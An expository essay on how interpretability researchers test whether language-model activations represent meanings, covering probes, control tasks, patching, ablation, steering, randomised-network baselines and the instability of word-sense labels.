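# Checking what language models represent when meaning has no formal specification

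## What is there to check against when meaning has no formal specification?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Many of its results are claims that a certain pattern of numbers inside a language model stands for something, such as a city, a grammatical role, or one sense of a word. To test such a claim, researchers need a record of the correct answers that doesn't come from the pattern itself. How good that record can be depends on the subject matter.

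In the board game Othello, researchers can check a claim about what a model represents against an exact answer. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line between two of the mover's own. Anyone who knows the rules and has the list of moves can work out whether each of the 64 squares is black, white or empty. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on nothing but lists of moves and claimed that its internal states encode the board. A short program can compute the true board for every game, so a reader can check that claim square by square.

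The meaning of "I went to the bank" is harder to check, because the words alone don't settle whether the sentence concerns a river or money. "Some of the students passed" contains no ambiguous word, but whether a listener concludes that others failed depends on whether the speaker has seen all the results. Othello has a *formal specification*, a rule that fixes the correct value of the thing represented for every input. Everyday English has no such rule covering every sentence in every context. Researchers therefore check their claims against a *reference standard*, a set of labels, predictions or judgements used in place of the rule.

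### Activations, and four ways to test them

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and then revises the vectors in a series of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an *activation*.

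Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that a token's starting vector carries no information about its neighbours; the layers add it. So "bank" starts with the same vector in every sentence, and the layers have to distinguish a riverbank from a financial bank. In models like ChatGPT, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so in "I went to the bank to fish", the activation at "bank" cannot reflect the words "to fish".

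A *representation* here is an internal state that carries information about something and that the model uses to stand for that thing. Carrying information and using it are separate, and researchers have different tools for studying each.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations, to test whether the activations contain that information. They might collect the activations at "bank" from a thousand sentences, label each one "river" or "money", train the probe on most of them and measure its accuracy on the rest. Garg (2026) warns in *How High Is 0.6?* that such a score has no fixed meaning, because simple facts about the input may already predict the label. Researchers therefore need to compare the score with a baseline.

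*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer for that prompt.

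*Ablation* removes or neutralises part of the activations to see what that part contributes. In "The film was not good", a researcher could replace the activation at "not" with the average activation from many other sentences and see whether the model goes on to praise the film. If the replacement comes from a run on one other input, the operation is the same as patching, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list "resample ablation" as a synonym for it in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

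*Steering* adds a vector to a model's activations to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. Researchers usually build the vector from the difference between activations under two contrasting conditions, as *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes. For example, subtracting the activations for gloomy film reviews from those for cheerful ones gives a vector that should make the model's next review more cheerful when added.

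The researcher has to supply labels such as "river", "money" or "cheerful", because none of these tools produces them. In Othello, it is easy to say where the labels come from.

### What an answer key makes possible

After training, the Othello model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. Their best probe, a small two-layer network, was wrong on 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the model was wrong on 26.2%. To test whether the model uses this information, they altered the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 test positions, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared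 with 2.68 when the activations were left alone. In a second set of 1,000 positions, which used boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The researchers could score this second test because the rules define the legal moves even on an impossible board.

Even here the choice of labels mattered. Li and colleagues had also tried linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, and these never got below a 20% error rate. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) also used linear probes, but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to over 99%. Both sets of labels describe the board correctly, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. So even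 a full specification of the correct answers doesn't determine which labels suit the model, and this problem remains when the subject is language.

Nor is ambiguity by itself what makes language hard to check. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained models on a mixture of Othello and variants with altered rules. In one variant a move flips only the outermost two of the trapped discs. Many opening sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards, so the moves leave the position open much as "bank" leaves its sense open. The correct prediction still has an exact form:

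P(x | s) = Σ_g P(g | s) · 1[x ∈ V(s, g)] / |V(s, g)|

Here s is the sequence of moves so far, g ranges over the games, and V(s, g) is the set of legal next moves under game g. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if move x is in that set and 0 otherwise. The formula divides the probability equally among the legal moves of each game, then weights each game by how likely it is given s. The trained models all scored above 0.98 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the correct distribution and 0 is random guessing. For a sentence like "I went to the bank", the possible meanings would take the place of the games, but nobody has a complete list of them or their probabilities.

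English text can also come with an answer key if the world it describes is small enough. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) uses two such worlds. Alchemy consists of human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing beakers of coloured liquid, with the beakers' contents annotated after every step. TextWorld generates text adventure games, and its simulator tracks every door, key and chest. The paper probes two language models, BART and T5, for the truth of statements such as "the chest is empty", including some that the text implies but never states.

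With T5, the probe got every fact right for 75.5% of the beakers in Alchemy, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed. In TextWorld, it did so for 96.9% of the objects and pairs of objects, compared with 81.8% for always guessing the most common state. It got the complete situation right only 14.3% of the time in Alchemy and 53.8% in TextWorld. Another experiment tested whether T5 uses the encoded information when it generates text. The researchers took two texts, one ending with the first beaker drained and the other with the second, and moved the second beaker's encoding from the second run into the first. No real text had produced this mixture, but 75.4% of the instructions T5 generated from it were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% without the swap.

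These are modest results on toy worlds, from models that are now old, but they show that what a model represents can be checked even when the text is in ordinary language. Alchemy has an answer key because its text is about a few beakers, whereas there is no answer key for a conversation about whether a friend was being sarcastic.

### How much of language does have rules

*Formal semantics*, the branch of linguistics that describes meaning with logic, gives exact rules for the meaning of some parts of language. Let A be the set of students and B the set of people who passed. "Some students passed" is true exactly when A and B share a member (A ∩ B ≠ ∅), "every student passed" when all members of A are in B (A ⊆ B), and "no student passed" when A and B share no members (A ∩ B = ∅). It follows mechanically from these rules that, if there are any students, "every student passed" entails "some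 students passed" and rules out "no student passed".

Li, Nye and Andreas took their method from a related theory, dynamic semantics. In this theory, a text narrows down an *information state*, the set of situations compatible with everything said so far. A statement can be true, false or unknown relative to that state. For example, "The only thing in the chest is an old key" makes "the chest contains the apple" false, but leaves unknown whether someone has eaten the apple.

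So a claim that a model represents negation or "every" can be checked against correct answers, at least in plain sentences. But formal semantics is incomplete. Its rule for "some" makes "Some of the students passed" true even when all of them passed, yet most listeners would feel misled by a teacher who said it knowing that everyone had passed. An *implicature* is something a speaker conveys without literally saying it, and the set-theoretic rule doesn't specify when a listener should infer one. The rule also doesn't determine which kind of bank someone went to. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) presents formal semantics alongside two other theories: grounded semantics, which ties words to perception and action, and distributional semantics, which derives a word's meaning from the words that appear around it in text. Neither of those provides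 correct answers for all of English.

### Four substitutes for the missing rule

Interpretability lacks true concept labels, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) puts it. Four substitutes do most of the work.

The oldest thing to check against is the dictionary. A *sense inventory* lists the senses of each word, and annotators tag each occurrence of a word like "bank" with one of them, giving a probe tags to predict. The main advantage is that lexicographers fixed the list before the experiment, so nobody can adjust it to suit a result. But they had to decide how finely to divide the senses, such as whether the bank that lends money is the same sense as the bank with a leaking roof. Speakers also constantly use words in ways the list doesn't cover. For example, a dictionary will not list the meaning of "China trip" in "Never ask two China trips to the same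 party," where it means a person who has recently been to China. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) borrows this example from the psychologist Herbert Clark.

Linguistic theory provides *contrast pairs*, sentences that differ in one respect, and predicts what effect the difference should have. One such pair is "some of the students passed" and "only some of the students passed". On the standard account, "not all" is a cancellable suggestion in the first and part of the literal meaning in the second, so the speaker can add "in fact, all of them did" to the first without contradiction. Such pairs isolate the property being tested. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* illustrates the need for this with sentiment and topic, where a researcher can learn whether a model treats the two separately only by observing cases in which one changes and the other doesn't.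 But the theory behind a prediction may be wrong, so when a model's activations don't match the prediction, the error may be in the claim about the model or in the linguistics.

Researchers can also ask people. For example, they can ask a hundred readers whether "some of the students passed" means that some failed, and use the full split of answers as the standard. This preserves graded and contested readings that a single label would erase, but it ties the standard to a particular group of readers and wording of the question. *Position* (2026) argues that every dataset machine-learning researchers call "ground truth" results from a series of human choices about the problem, the people and the equipment. Even coreference, the relation between expressions that pick out the same thing, such as "Robert" and "he", has competing definitions. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural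 Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) documents these in the main datasets and reports that models that do better on one benchmark can do worse on another. If annotators need a convention for "he", they need one for hints and irony too, and researchers dispute what to do when annotators disagree.

The last substitute is the model's own behaviour. If an activation at "bank" encodes the river sense, patching it into another sentence should shift the continuation towards water. This test needs no annotators or theory of word meaning, and it can reveal distinctions that people do not draw. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe two approaches. The first starts from a human concept and looks for the part of the network that matches it, while the second starts from the parts and tries to find out what they do. They favour developing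 the second because networks may use unfamiliar concepts. They cite a small model that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only afterwards.

Behaviour is an imperfect standard, though, because it can be right for the wrong reasons. Bender and Koller recount a test of argument comprehension on which the language model BERT did surprisingly well, until other researchers added examples that negated one piece of each original. BERT's score then fell to chance because it had relied on telltale words. Likewise, a patching result can show that an activation drives the output without showing that "river sense" is the right name for what the activation carries.

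### Two views of what the target is

Behind the choice of standard is a disagreement about what meaning is, and therefore about what a model would have to represent.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and something outside language. Let E be the set of expressions and I the set of *communicative intents*, the things speakers want to get across. Meaning is then a set of pairs M ⊆ E × I, and understanding is recovering the intent i from the expression e. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, links expressions to their conventional meanings S, which stay constant across contexts. A listener works out the intent from the conventional meaning, the situation and guesses about the speaker's mind.

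They argue that a system trained only on form (the strings themselves) has no signal from which to learn either relation. They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers. It learns the statistics of their messages so well that it can impersonate one of them in small talk. Then the other speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it went. The octopus has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it can only reply with something that fitted similar messages before. In a companion example about Java, a system that has seen every program on GitHub, but no inputs or outputs, has no way to learn what running a program does. They accept that internal states capture similarity between words, and call this a weak reflection of meaning.

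Bender and Koller say their argument doesn't apply to systems whose training data include more than form, such as pictures or explicit labels for how two texts relate. Today's chatbots go through a second phase of training in which people or other AI systems rate their replies, so it is debatable how far the argument applies to them.

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) rejects that starting point. It argues that a term's meaning lies mostly in its *conceptual role*, meaning its relations to other concepts, and that reference is one optional part of this role. Many meaningful expressions, such as "perpetual motion machine", refer to nothing, and reference seems not to fix the meaning even of concrete words. People recognise a postage stamp made of glass, or one that exists only as an online payment, though they never considered such things when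 they learned the word. They recognise both by the role a stamp plays, which is that one pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that someone delivers the letter. Likewise, the symbol AND means conjunction only because it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way.

Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we can tell whether a model has meanings only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not from its training data or architecture. They think a model could learn such relations from text, because human concepts shaped the text, and that existing evidence suggests models have done so to some extent.

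The two views call for different checks. Suppose a model's state for "coconut" stands in all the right relations to its states for "palm", "shell" and "milk". Piantadosi and Hill would say the model has some of the meaning of "coconut". Bender and Koller would ask what connects any of those states to coconuts, or to what a speaker wants done with one. The same disagreement applies to the beaker experiments. Li, Nye and Andreas presented their findings as an empirical response to Bender and Koller, but conceded that the catapult story involves a far richer world than a row of beakers.

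*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also describes Ellie Pavlick's position that studies of the models' representations should decide the question, rather than thought experiments alone. Her proposal assumes that such studies can single out one interpretation of what they find, which is disputed.

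## When does finding a meaning in a model's activations show that the model represents it?

Pavlick's proposal, that studies of a model's internal states should decide whether it understands language, depends on what counts as representing something. Machine-learning papers often use "representation" for any activation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that this usage makes every causal step between input and output a representation, so that calling something a representation explains nothing. An activation at "bank" correlates with the word's sense, the topic of the text, the length of the sentence so far and much else, but presumably the model doesn't represent all of these.

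*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) distinguishes the *vehicle* of a representation, such as a direction in activation space, from its *content*, such as the river sense of "bank". Interpretability papers use "feature" for both, which hides a gap in the evidence. A direction that separates river sentences from money sentences is a candidate vehicle, but we need further evidence to conclude that its content is "river" rather than "outdoors" or "near a word like *fish*".

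### What a representation has to do

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for deciding whether a model's activations represent a property, and an experiment to test each. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

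A probe tests for information. Let Z be the property and h the activation. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once h is known. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy loss, can't fall below H(Z | h). So if the two senses of "bank" are equally common, which makes H(Z) one bit, and a probe has an average loss of 0.4 bits, the activations carry at least 0.6 bits about the sense. The guarantee runs in one direction only, because a probe may also fail for being the wrong kind of probe.

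Harding proposes testing whether a model uses information about Z by removing that information, leaving the rest of the activation alone, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural moves both to 50%, the model was using it. If the probabilities instead become 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the output may be worse, but the model still treats the subject as singular.

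The misrepresentation criterion is meant to explain errors. In one of Harding's invented cases, the language model BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its activations encode "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the encoded part of speech to "noun" and checks whether BERT then accepts the sentence. The test requires knowing the correct label, which is easy for "waltzes" but hard for a sentence that people interpret differently. Harding's definitions allow the correct answer to be a probability distribution over labels, such as 70% river and 30% money, but someone would have to justify those numbers.

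Yetman offers four conditions that are together enough for representation, but doesn't insist that all four are necessary. An internal state carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman illustrates the conditions with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, and its owner can exploit that information by navigating with it. Using the map to mop up milk wouldn't exploit that information. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but the owner does nothing that depends on the ink, so the map doesn't represent it.

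Unlike Harding, Yetman has no separate condition for misrepresentation and doesn't tie representation to success. Someone who consistently holds the map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they still have a map. Similarly, a model's early layers could represent the sense of "bank" even if its later layers always responded to it wrongly. I think Yetman's view is the better one of the map, but it makes representation harder to test for, because experimenters can no longer do so by looking for a drop in performance.

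In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) address the narrower question of whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false and relies on those marks. They set four standards, which a model can meet to varying degrees. *Accuracy* means the decoded beliefs are mostly true where the model ought to know the answer. *Coherence* means the beliefs fit together logically and stay the same when sentences are rephrased. *Uniformity* means one decoding method works across subjects, so a direction that indicates truth in geography but falsehood in arithmetic fails. *Use* means the model's output depends on the decoded beliefs.

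Testing accuracy requires an answer key, which excludes sentences like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", but coherence can be tested without one. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer's confidence that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. Coherence checks are useful for meaning in general, because people can often agree that two sentences mean the same thing without agreeing on exactly what they mean. But coherence is a weak test on its own, since Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "most Westerners believe this" would pass roughly the same checks as "this is true".

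Most of these conditions carry over to word senses:

| Condition | Test of the claim that an activation at "bank" represents the word's sense |
| --- | --- |
| Information (Harding, Yetman) | A probe predicts the sense in sentences it was not trained on |
| Use (Harding, Herrmann and Levinstein); exploitability, behaviour and role (Yetman) | Changing the encoded sense moves the model's continuation between water and money |
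| Misrepresentation (Harding) | Where the model takes "bank" the wrong way, correcting the encoded sense repairs the continuation |
| Accuracy (Herrmann and Levinstein) | The decoded sense is right in sentences that nobody finds ambiguous |
| Coherence (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Paraphrases get the same decoded sense |
| Uniformity (Herrmann and Levinstein) | One probe works in news, fiction and conversation |

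### How a probe succeeds without a representation

Much of the published evidence concerns only the information condition, and even there a high probe score can mislead. One reason is that the probe can learn the task on its own. An activation usually preserves the identity of its word, so a flexible probe with enough training data can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "eat" a verb, whether or not the model distinguishes nouns from verbs.

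Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test probes with a *control task*. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For part-of-speech tagging, "dog" might get the label for a past-tense verb in every sentence. The labels have no linguistic basis, so a probe can predict them in new sentences only by identifying the word and applying the label learned for it in training. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

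Hewitt and Liang ran this comparison on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden-layer probe could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, which its accuracy on the real tags doesn't show. When they cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, it still scored 97.2% on the real tags, and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the 1,000-unit probe did slightly better on the random labels than on the real ones.

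Selectivity can also change a conclusion about which layer of a model holds information. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, so the probe may rely on it more there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a problem with this measure. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, about 20 points below its score on the real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although it was the most selective in the paper's other tests. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the random labels, which would mean that success on them must come from the probe alone. I think this doubt is fair, because the random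 label depends only on the word, and the activations encode the word. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust a probe's score, but it doesn't measure exactly how much the probe contributed.

A probe can also pick up surface cues that accompany the meaning. Azaria and Mitchell's probes seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. Their statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein describe an earlier test in which they added negations. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences. The probes had found something that coincided with truth only in the original data. Adding negations is easy, but it's much harder to rule out that a probe detects something like "true and easy to verify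 online".

Control tasks don't catch this second problem. An example shows why *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes too strong a claim when it says that high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the representation genuinely encodes the property.

### A worked example: 90%, 88% and 70%

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 sentences containing "bank", half about rivers and half about money, trains a probe on 800 of them and tests it on the other 200. The probe gets 90% right. A *bag-of-words* classifier, which uses the words in each sentence but not their order or anything from the model, gets 88%. A random-label control gets 70%.

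Hewitt and Liang's control needs some adapting because it fixes one random label per word. Here the word is always "bank", so every sentence would get the same label and the control would score 100%. The researcher could instead draw a random label for each verb, so that, for example, every sentence with "reached" counts as "money" and every sentence with "robbed" as "river". For a left-to-right model, the bag-of-words classifier should see only the words up to "bank", because the activation there doesn't depend on later words.

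Guessing would score 50%, so the score of 90% shows that the activations carry information about the sense. The probe can reach 70% by memorising arbitrary links between verbs and labels, so this kind of memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole 90%. But the selectivity of 20 points doesn't mean that 20 points of the score come from a representation of the sense.

The word list's 88% is a more serious problem. With 200 test sentences, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the probe's 90% isn't clearly better. The researcher can no longer offer the 90% as evidence that the model represents which sense applies, because the activations might just retain words like "fish" and "loan", and the probe might be inferring the sense from them. But the comparison doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of the sense, since the probe could easily get the same score on these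 sentences if the model had one.

A better test would use pairs of sentences that contain the same words in a different order, such as "The cashier who married a fisherman left the bank" and "The fisherman who married a cashier left the bank". A bag-of-words classifier has to give both sentences the same answer. If readers agree that the cashier left a building and the fisherman left a riverside, the classifier scores exactly 50% on such pairs. A probe that still scored 90% would be much more interesting, because it couldn't be relying only on which words are present.

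*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control task in a similar way. It uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives every activation at a given position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

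*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes a similar bag-of-words comparison on a published result. Ji-An and colleagues had computed labels from a Llama model's activations, shown the model some labelled examples, and found that it could predict the labels of new sentences. They took this as evidence that the model has access to its own internal states. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the average of each sentence's starting vectors, before any layer had processed them. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, so the words of a sentence were enough to predict its label.

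### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The result came from running many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same kind of problem. It uses "dead salmon" for an explanation that a method produces from a system known to lack what the explanation describes.

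The paper's simplest example is a copy of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. The paper notes that the correlations would probably not survive a correction for multiple tests. But it also cites earlier findings that methods from across much of interpretability research produce plausible explanations of random networks. These methods include maps of which inputs matter, sparse autoencoders, searches for circuits, and causal abstraction, which matches a network to a simpler causal model.

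The probe succeeds on a random network because random weights still give each word its own vector. The activations therefore keep a scrambled record of which words a review contains, and the probe can learn that "awful" suggests a negative review. For the same reason, a probe trained on a randomised model would probably do quite well with the invented "bank" sentences.

The paper proposes to test each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses about where it came from. To test whether training matters, a researcher applies the same method to B randomised copies of the network and calculates

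p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, p is 1/101 (about 0.01) if none matches the trained network, and 13/101 (about 0.13) if twelve do. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none matches.

In three trials with 100 copies each, this test weakened some familiar results. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random copies at any layer, although the gap grew in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. In the third trial, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Its starting vectors already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This figure fell to about 38% by the end of the randomised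 layers, but rose slightly through the trained ones. So the trained layers added some geographic information, but much of what the probe found was already in the starting vectors.

A layer that fails the test may still contain the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that much of the information about parts of speech is available from the word vectors and survives random processing. The comparison measures how much the trained layers add, which is usually what people mean when they say that a model has worked something out. Li and colleagues made this kind of comparison in the Othello study by also probing an untrained copy of their model.

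Other rival explanations call for other comparisons. Randomising one block of layers tests whether that block matters, and shuffling the labels tests whether the method finds patterns where there are none. The paper also suggests randomly rotating the activations, which may help with claims about individual neurons but doesn't help with linear probes, because a retrained linear probe does just as well after a rotation. A researcher has to choose the comparison that tests the most worrying rival explanation. None of these comparisons shows that the model uses the information, and the paper lists as a separate error reporting that a concept is linearly decodable as evidence that the network computes it.

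### From decodable to used

Ablation tests for use directly, but only if it removes the right thing. A common method is *null-space projection*. The researcher trains a linear probe for the property, takes its direction w (scaled to length 1), and removes that component from every activation:

h′ = h − (w · h) w

The probe now gives the same output for every sentence, because w · h′ is always 0. Another probe may still detect the property in a different direction, so the researcher trains a new one and repeats the procedure until linear probes do no better than chance. Harding uses several probes because nobody knows how the model's later layers decode the information. Each successful probe corresponds to one way they might do it, and an ablation that works against only one probe may leave the model unaffected.

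But w points towards whatever helps to predict the label. Suppose two numbers in the activation at "bank" matter: x₁ is +1 for the river sense and −1 for the money sense, and x₂ is +1 if the text is about nature and −1 if it is about business. They agree in 90% of sentences. Because real activations are noisy, a probe for the sense predicts better if it also uses the topic. If it weights the two numbers equally, w = (1, 1)/√2. Projecting out w leaves only the difference x₁ − x₂, which is 0 whenever sense and topic agree, so in 90% of sentences it deletes the topic along with the sense. If the model then stops writing about water, that may be because the projection removed the information that the text is about nature.

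An edit can also disturb a property that is uncorrelated with the target, because one activation carries many kinds of information. In Harding's example, BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children [blank] at us" and gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher removes the information about singular and plural, and the difference disappears. But if the edit has also disturbed the information about which noun is the subject, the researcher will attribute the change to the wrong property.

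Harding suggests training probes for other properties too and checking that their predictions barely change after the edit. Researchers can also compare the edit with a random one of the same size, as Elazar and colleagues did when they projected activations into a random subspace, or use only sentences in which the two properties don't match in the usual way. For "bank", these could be business articles about riversides and nature writing about loans. If no edit can change one property without the other, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

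An ablation that has no effect is also hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers remove. The model may have been using the deleted information but had another way to reach the same answer.

Steering tests whether a model uses a representation by adding information instead of removing it. If an activation represents the sense of "bank", pushing it in the direction for the river sense should make the model write about water. Researchers often steer with the probe's direction, assuming that the direction that best detects a concept is also the best one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested that assumption on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

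An analogy gives a reason to doubt that finding a meaning in a model's activations shows that the model represents it. Two microphones stand by a road. Microphone A picks up a speaker and the traffic, and microphone B picks up only the traffic. The best way to detect the speaker is to subtract B from A, so the detector gives B a large negative weight even though B contains no speech. But when the speaker starts talking, only the signal at A changes, so imitating speech would mean adding only to A.

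Sadeghi and Becker's directions run between these two extremes. Let Δμ be the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it, and let Σ describe how activations vary among texts of the same kind. Each direction is proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects heavily for the background variation, like subtracting microphone B. As λ grows, the correction fades and the direction approaches Δμ, like using A alone. They tested each direction both as a probe and for steering. A stronger push changes more of everything, so they compared steering effects at a fixed side effect, measured by how much the push altered the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences.

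The best direction for probing differed from the best direction for steering in all three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment. The best probes ranked a text with the concept above one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for Δμ. Steering worked best in directions closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ. The same ordering appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

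The sentiment results are less stark. The best probe steered about as well as Δμ, and a direction between the two did 27% to 56% better than Δμ, but this advantage shrank or vanished when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering. They calculated their directions from a formula, so the results may not extend to probes trained in other ways. Still, the separation held with matching texts, and I expect it to appear for word senses too, because the argument about background variation doesn't depend on the concept.

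If adding a probe's direction does nothing, the model may still be using the information, so the researcher should try the difference in means before concluding that it isn't. Successful steering also needs a baseline. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on trivia questions. Among questions to which the models had been giving varying wrong answers, the share they declined to answer rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so some of the effect, at least in Llama and Qwen, came from disturbing answers that the model was already unsure of.

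## How do models separate the senses of one word?

Unlike the senses of "bank", those of most words aren't easy to list. When a model's activations don't match a list of a word's senses, the model may have confused two senses or may just divide the word's uses differently.

### Where one sense stops and another starts

A word is *homonymous* if its meanings are unrelated, such as the bark of a tree and the bark of a dog. It is *polysemous* if its meanings are related, such as "chicken" for the animal and for the meat. *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021) cites estimates that about 7% of English word forms are homonymous and as many as 84% are polysemous.

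The boundary between homonymy and polysemy is uncertain. One test is shared etymology and another is conceptual relatedness, but they can give different answers because meanings with a common origin can drift until they seem unrelated. Trott and Bergen looked up 115 words in Merriam-Webster and the Oxford English Dictionary. The dictionaries differed on whether an electric drill and a gruelling drill belong under one entry. For three other words, including "novel", neither dictionary distinguished the two meanings, although a "best-selling novel" is a work and a "thick novel" is a physical object. Scoring a model against either dictionary would therefore give it no credit for separating those two uses of "novel".

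Researchers often take their sense labels from WordNet, an electronic dictionary with very fine sense distinctions. *Measuring Word Meaning in Context* (Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord, 2013) collects figures in which annotators who have to pick one WordNet sense per sentence agree only about 67% to 79% of the time. Merging similar senses raises agreement to around 90% for most words, but not for "leave", even after its senses were regrouped several times.

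Erk and colleagues asked annotators to rate how well every WordNet sense of a word applied, from 1 to 5, instead of choosing one sense. For "dismiss" in "it is easy to dismiss our actions as irrelevant", all eight annotators gave "bar from attention or consideration" a 5. Six gave "declare void" a 1, but the other two gave it a 4. For "paper" in a sentence about a "separate paper" in preparation, all three annotators gave "scholarly article" a 5, and they gave "essay" a 3, a 3 and a 5. The ratings of any two of the eight annotators had a correlation of between 0.52 and 0.72, so the answers weren't careless. Annotators found that several senses applied at once, and a coarser list of senses didn't remove the overlap.

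Kilgarriff (2008) argues in *I don't believe in word senses* that a word has senses only relative to some purpose. In his view, the basic facts are the word's recorded uses, which lexicographers group into senses to suit that purpose. A translator, for example, needs to distinguish only the uses that call for different words in the other language.

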